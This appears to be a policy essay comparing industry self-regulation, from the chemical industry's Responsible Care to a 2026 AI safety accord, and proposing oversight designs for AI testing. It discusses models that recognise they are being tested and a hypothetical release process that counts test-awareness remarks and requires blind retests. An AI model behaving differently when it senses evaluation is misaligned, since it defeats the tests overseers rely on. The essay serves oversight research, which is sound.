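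King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used reports of toxic emissions that American factories must send to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. Some chemicals are much more dangerous than others, so they gave each one a weight, w, and added up a facility's emissions, e, as

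E = Σ w × e

Each chemical's weight is 1 divided by the number of pounds a company may accidentally spill before it has to report the spill. This threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that emitted 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 10 + 1 = 11.

Large plants and those making dirtier products emit more. King and Lenox therefore estimated how much a facility would emit each year given its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate. They averaged these differences for each company, giving more weight to larger facilities, and tracked changes in both this relative score and total emissions.

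Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler analyses they improved their relative score more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company or facility with itself over time, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison could detect an effect only through the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The evidence that the programme did not speed up members' improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed their improvement.

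The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a Responsible Care member could truthfully advertise great progress after joining. The comparison with non-members shows that the program probably was not the cause, but there is no similar comparison for INPO's figures.

Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were also more likely to be members. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identified the general problems as adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding. Poor performers join to look respectable, members make less effort once they have the label, and everyone hopes to benefit from a reputation that others maintain. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already found such collective action problems in Responsible Care.

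King and Lenox cautioned that members may have reported their emissions more honestly than others, which would make them look dirtier, and that the programme may have reduced accidents or injuries, which the study did not cover. The association's vice president of Responsible Care responded to criticism by saying that the programme had changed significantly during 2002 and replaced its old codes, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

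The contrast with INPO suggests that peer pressure needs the backing of a powerful outsider, though comparing two industries cannot prove this. INPO also had fewer members, and regulation limited the competition between them, so a company lost less by being careful. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge each company.

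### The White House accord

Jennifer Nash, who studied trade association codes, observed that these codes arise in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control. AI companies were in that position on 29 September 2026, when the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement at the White House with President Donald Trump. The agreement is titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

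The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will make sure these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess them. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices.

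As written, this is stronger than the original Responsible Care because it includes an outside auditor. But like Responsible Care, it requires procedures without setting a level of safety. It names no test or pass mark, and the published wording does not specify who chooses the auditor, whether the public will see the reports, or what happens to a company that ignores them. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). That would make it resemble INPO, but none of the four layers commits a company to inspection by its rivals.

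The accord also had little threat of government action behind it. It is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that earlier the same day he had promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. In the meantime, a company could make its promises more binding by copying them into its published safety framework, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its framework.

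Because all these companies signed, the signature does not help anyone tell a careful developer from a careless one. The companies were also already taking some of the measures or had promised to. OpenAI's decision the day before to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than a signature, but outsiders could not see how close the decision was or who had argued for it.

The accord is self-regulation by firms, not by a profession. Its parties are companies that share the industry's reputation. King and Lenox pointed out that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think, without fixing the underlying problem. A profession also has a reputation to protect, but its members are individuals whose interests are not all tied to the same product. A tester at Google loses nothing when a tester at OpenAI refuses to sign, and might think less of her if she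 signed dishonestly.

None of the accord's four layers gives an individual tester a duty to speak or a right to be heard. The external auditor might ask for her opinion, but the company could comply with the accord's wording even if nobody asked. Firms also created INPO, but it made the judgement of experienced plant staff central to its inspections and could escalate that judgement if a company ignored it.

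### Four designs for AI

Several proposals would similarly let people outside an AI company learn what its professionals judge. They differ in what they measure and whether anyone has the power to act on the result.

| Design | What it measures | Whose judgement counts | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit standards board | Whether audits use sound, current methods | The board's experts and the auditors who apply its methods | A regulator or customer that requires such audits |
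| Independent certification | The effects of an AI system in use | The certifier | Buyers, investors and regulators |
| Evaluators inside the company | The company's tests, controls and daily practice | The evaluators | The company, or a regulator if the law provides for it |
| Whistleblower protection | Nothing in advance | The employee who reports | The authority that receives the report |

David Manheim and others argued for the first of these in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2025). They thought simply writing more standards could do harm, because AI changes quickly and companies could choose among inconsistent rules. They wanted a permanent board to develop auditing methods and keep them up to date, as similar bodies do in fields such as accounting. They also wanted auditors to examine the whole process of developing a model as well as the finished product.

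A board like this could give AI testers a shared, specific standard for a competent test, which they now lack. If it decided that a score doesn't count when the model has shown signs of recognising the test, a tester who objected to such a score could cite that rule rather than a personal worry. The board would also make it easier to notice when a company relaxed its methods, because the company would be departing from a standard it did not write. But the people with the most relevant knowledge work for the companies, which would have strong reasons to seek seats on the board. The standard also wouldn't constrain a company that nobody requires to follow it.

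Certification would rely on customers more than on officials. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* distinguishes responsible AI, meaning good processes inside a company, from trustworthy AI, meaning good effects that outsiders can verify. To judge whether a car is safe, buyers rely on independent tests and records of what happens on the road rather than on the dealer's word. Without such evidence for AI, buyers discount every company's claims equally. Voluntarily publishing more information might hurt a careful company, because it reveals weaknesses to competitors and potential litigants that a less open rival would keep private.

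The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with better responsible AI practices were likely to be more successful financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risk as good. A certificate might help such investors, but certification suits common harms much better than catastrophes. It is less useful for deciding whether to release a system, because evidence about effects in use arrives after the release, and a first year without an epidemic is weak evidence about a rare danger. Customers might also care more about whether a system is accurate and fair to them than about whether it could help someone poison other people.

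Evaluators who work inside a company could learn things that a certificate doesn't record. Anthropic committed to an arrangement of this kind in September 2026, and Newsom asked in his executive order for recommendations on whether California's verification organisations should work inside laboratories. On-site evaluators could see failed tests as well as successful ones, and hear about doubts before anyone had written them down. They could also do some of the practical negotiation that Huising and Silbey saw among university safety staff.

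Being there every day also makes capture more likely. An evaluator who eats lunch with the testers may start to find their shortcuts reasonable. The NRC, which stations inspectors at nuclear plants, limits how long each inspector may stay at one plant, and an AI regulator could do the same. Who can end the arrangement matters even more. If the company invited the evaluators and can send them home, they may hesitate to write a damaging report. If the law required their presence and a regulator chose and paid them, they would be closer to the auditors in Gujarat's reformed system.

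### What SB 53 does for a worried tester

Whistleblower protection is the only one of the four designs that starts with the professional's own judgement. SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

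If the company punishes her and she sues, she must show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. This rule would help in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissals. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

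The protection has limits that matter for professional norms. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at Anthropic until a week before he resigned, so the law probably did not cover him for most of his time there, although other Californian laws protect employees who report illegal conduct. The law also does not list outside researchers among the people to whom an employee may report, so it would not clearly cover conversations like those that the dismissed OpenAI researchers had with METR and Ryan Greenblatt. A tester may therefore lose her legal protection if she seeks a second opinion from the people best able to give one.

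She may also not be sure enough. The two testers in the release decision suspect that the true figure is above 20, but they might struggle to show a "specific and substantial danger". Their position would be much stronger if the company's framework included a specific promise to repeat any test that the model appeared to recognise. Releasing the model without a repeat would then break the framework and so breach SB 53. The testers would have something definite to report, and an official could understand it without being able to interpret the transcripts.

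### How the release decision would run

Suppose the company works under a combination of these designs. A standards board has ruled that if a model's output mentions being tested in more than 2% of sessions, a second team must repeat the test in a more realistic form, without knowing the first score. The company has put this rule in its safety framework. A regulator has placed an evaluator in the company's building and pays her from a levy on all large developers. The people who ran a test must sign the safety statement or explain in writing why they won't, and the evaluator receives both the signatures and the explanations.

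The first team reports a rise of 17 points, and the two doubters decline to sign. Their manager cannot release the model by finding two other signatories, because the evaluator already has the doubters' reasons. The evaluator reads the transcripts, counts remarks about testing in 6% of sessions and tells the company that the rule applies. Nobody has to prove that the doubters are right about the true figure, because their judgement is enough to prompt the evaluator's review, and the resulting count triggers a second test, which takes two weeks.

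If the second score is 23, the company must spend three months building safeguards, even if its staff object to the delay. If it is 16 and the model makes no remarks, the doubters will probably sign, and the company can release the model with better evidence than it had before. A score of 18 with remarks in 5% of sessions would be harder to handle, because it is below the limit but no more reliable than the first score. The company's testers, the evaluator and a few outside experts would then each have to give a reasoned opinion in writing, as O'Neill would want, and the regulator would have to decide whether to allow the release.

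The regulator would first ask for another test. If the company refused, the regulator could publish the disagreement, then impose a fine, and finally suspend the release. Since the harm might be irreversible, it would need the power to hold the model back during the earlier steps. If the regulator gave in to the company too easily, as NRC officials did over Davis-Besse, the two testers could still go to the Attorney General.

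These layers add less protection than they seem to if they depend on the same people. Suppose the testers have a 60% chance of reporting a misleading result, and the evaluator has a 30% chance of noticing it herself. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one of them raises the problem is 1 − (0.4 × 0.7), or 72%. If the evaluator notices only what the testers point out, it stays at 60%. She therefore needs her own access to the transcripts and enough time to read some that nobody has recommended.

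The arrangement would also cause delays when nothing was wrong. Testers may trigger the two-week delay too readily, especially if colleagues admire caution, and a company might respond by hiring people who seldom object. The regulator could watch for both problems by comparing how often each company's testers raise doubts and how often the second test confirms them. It should not set a target for either figure, because a company could meet the target by telling its testers when to raise doubts.
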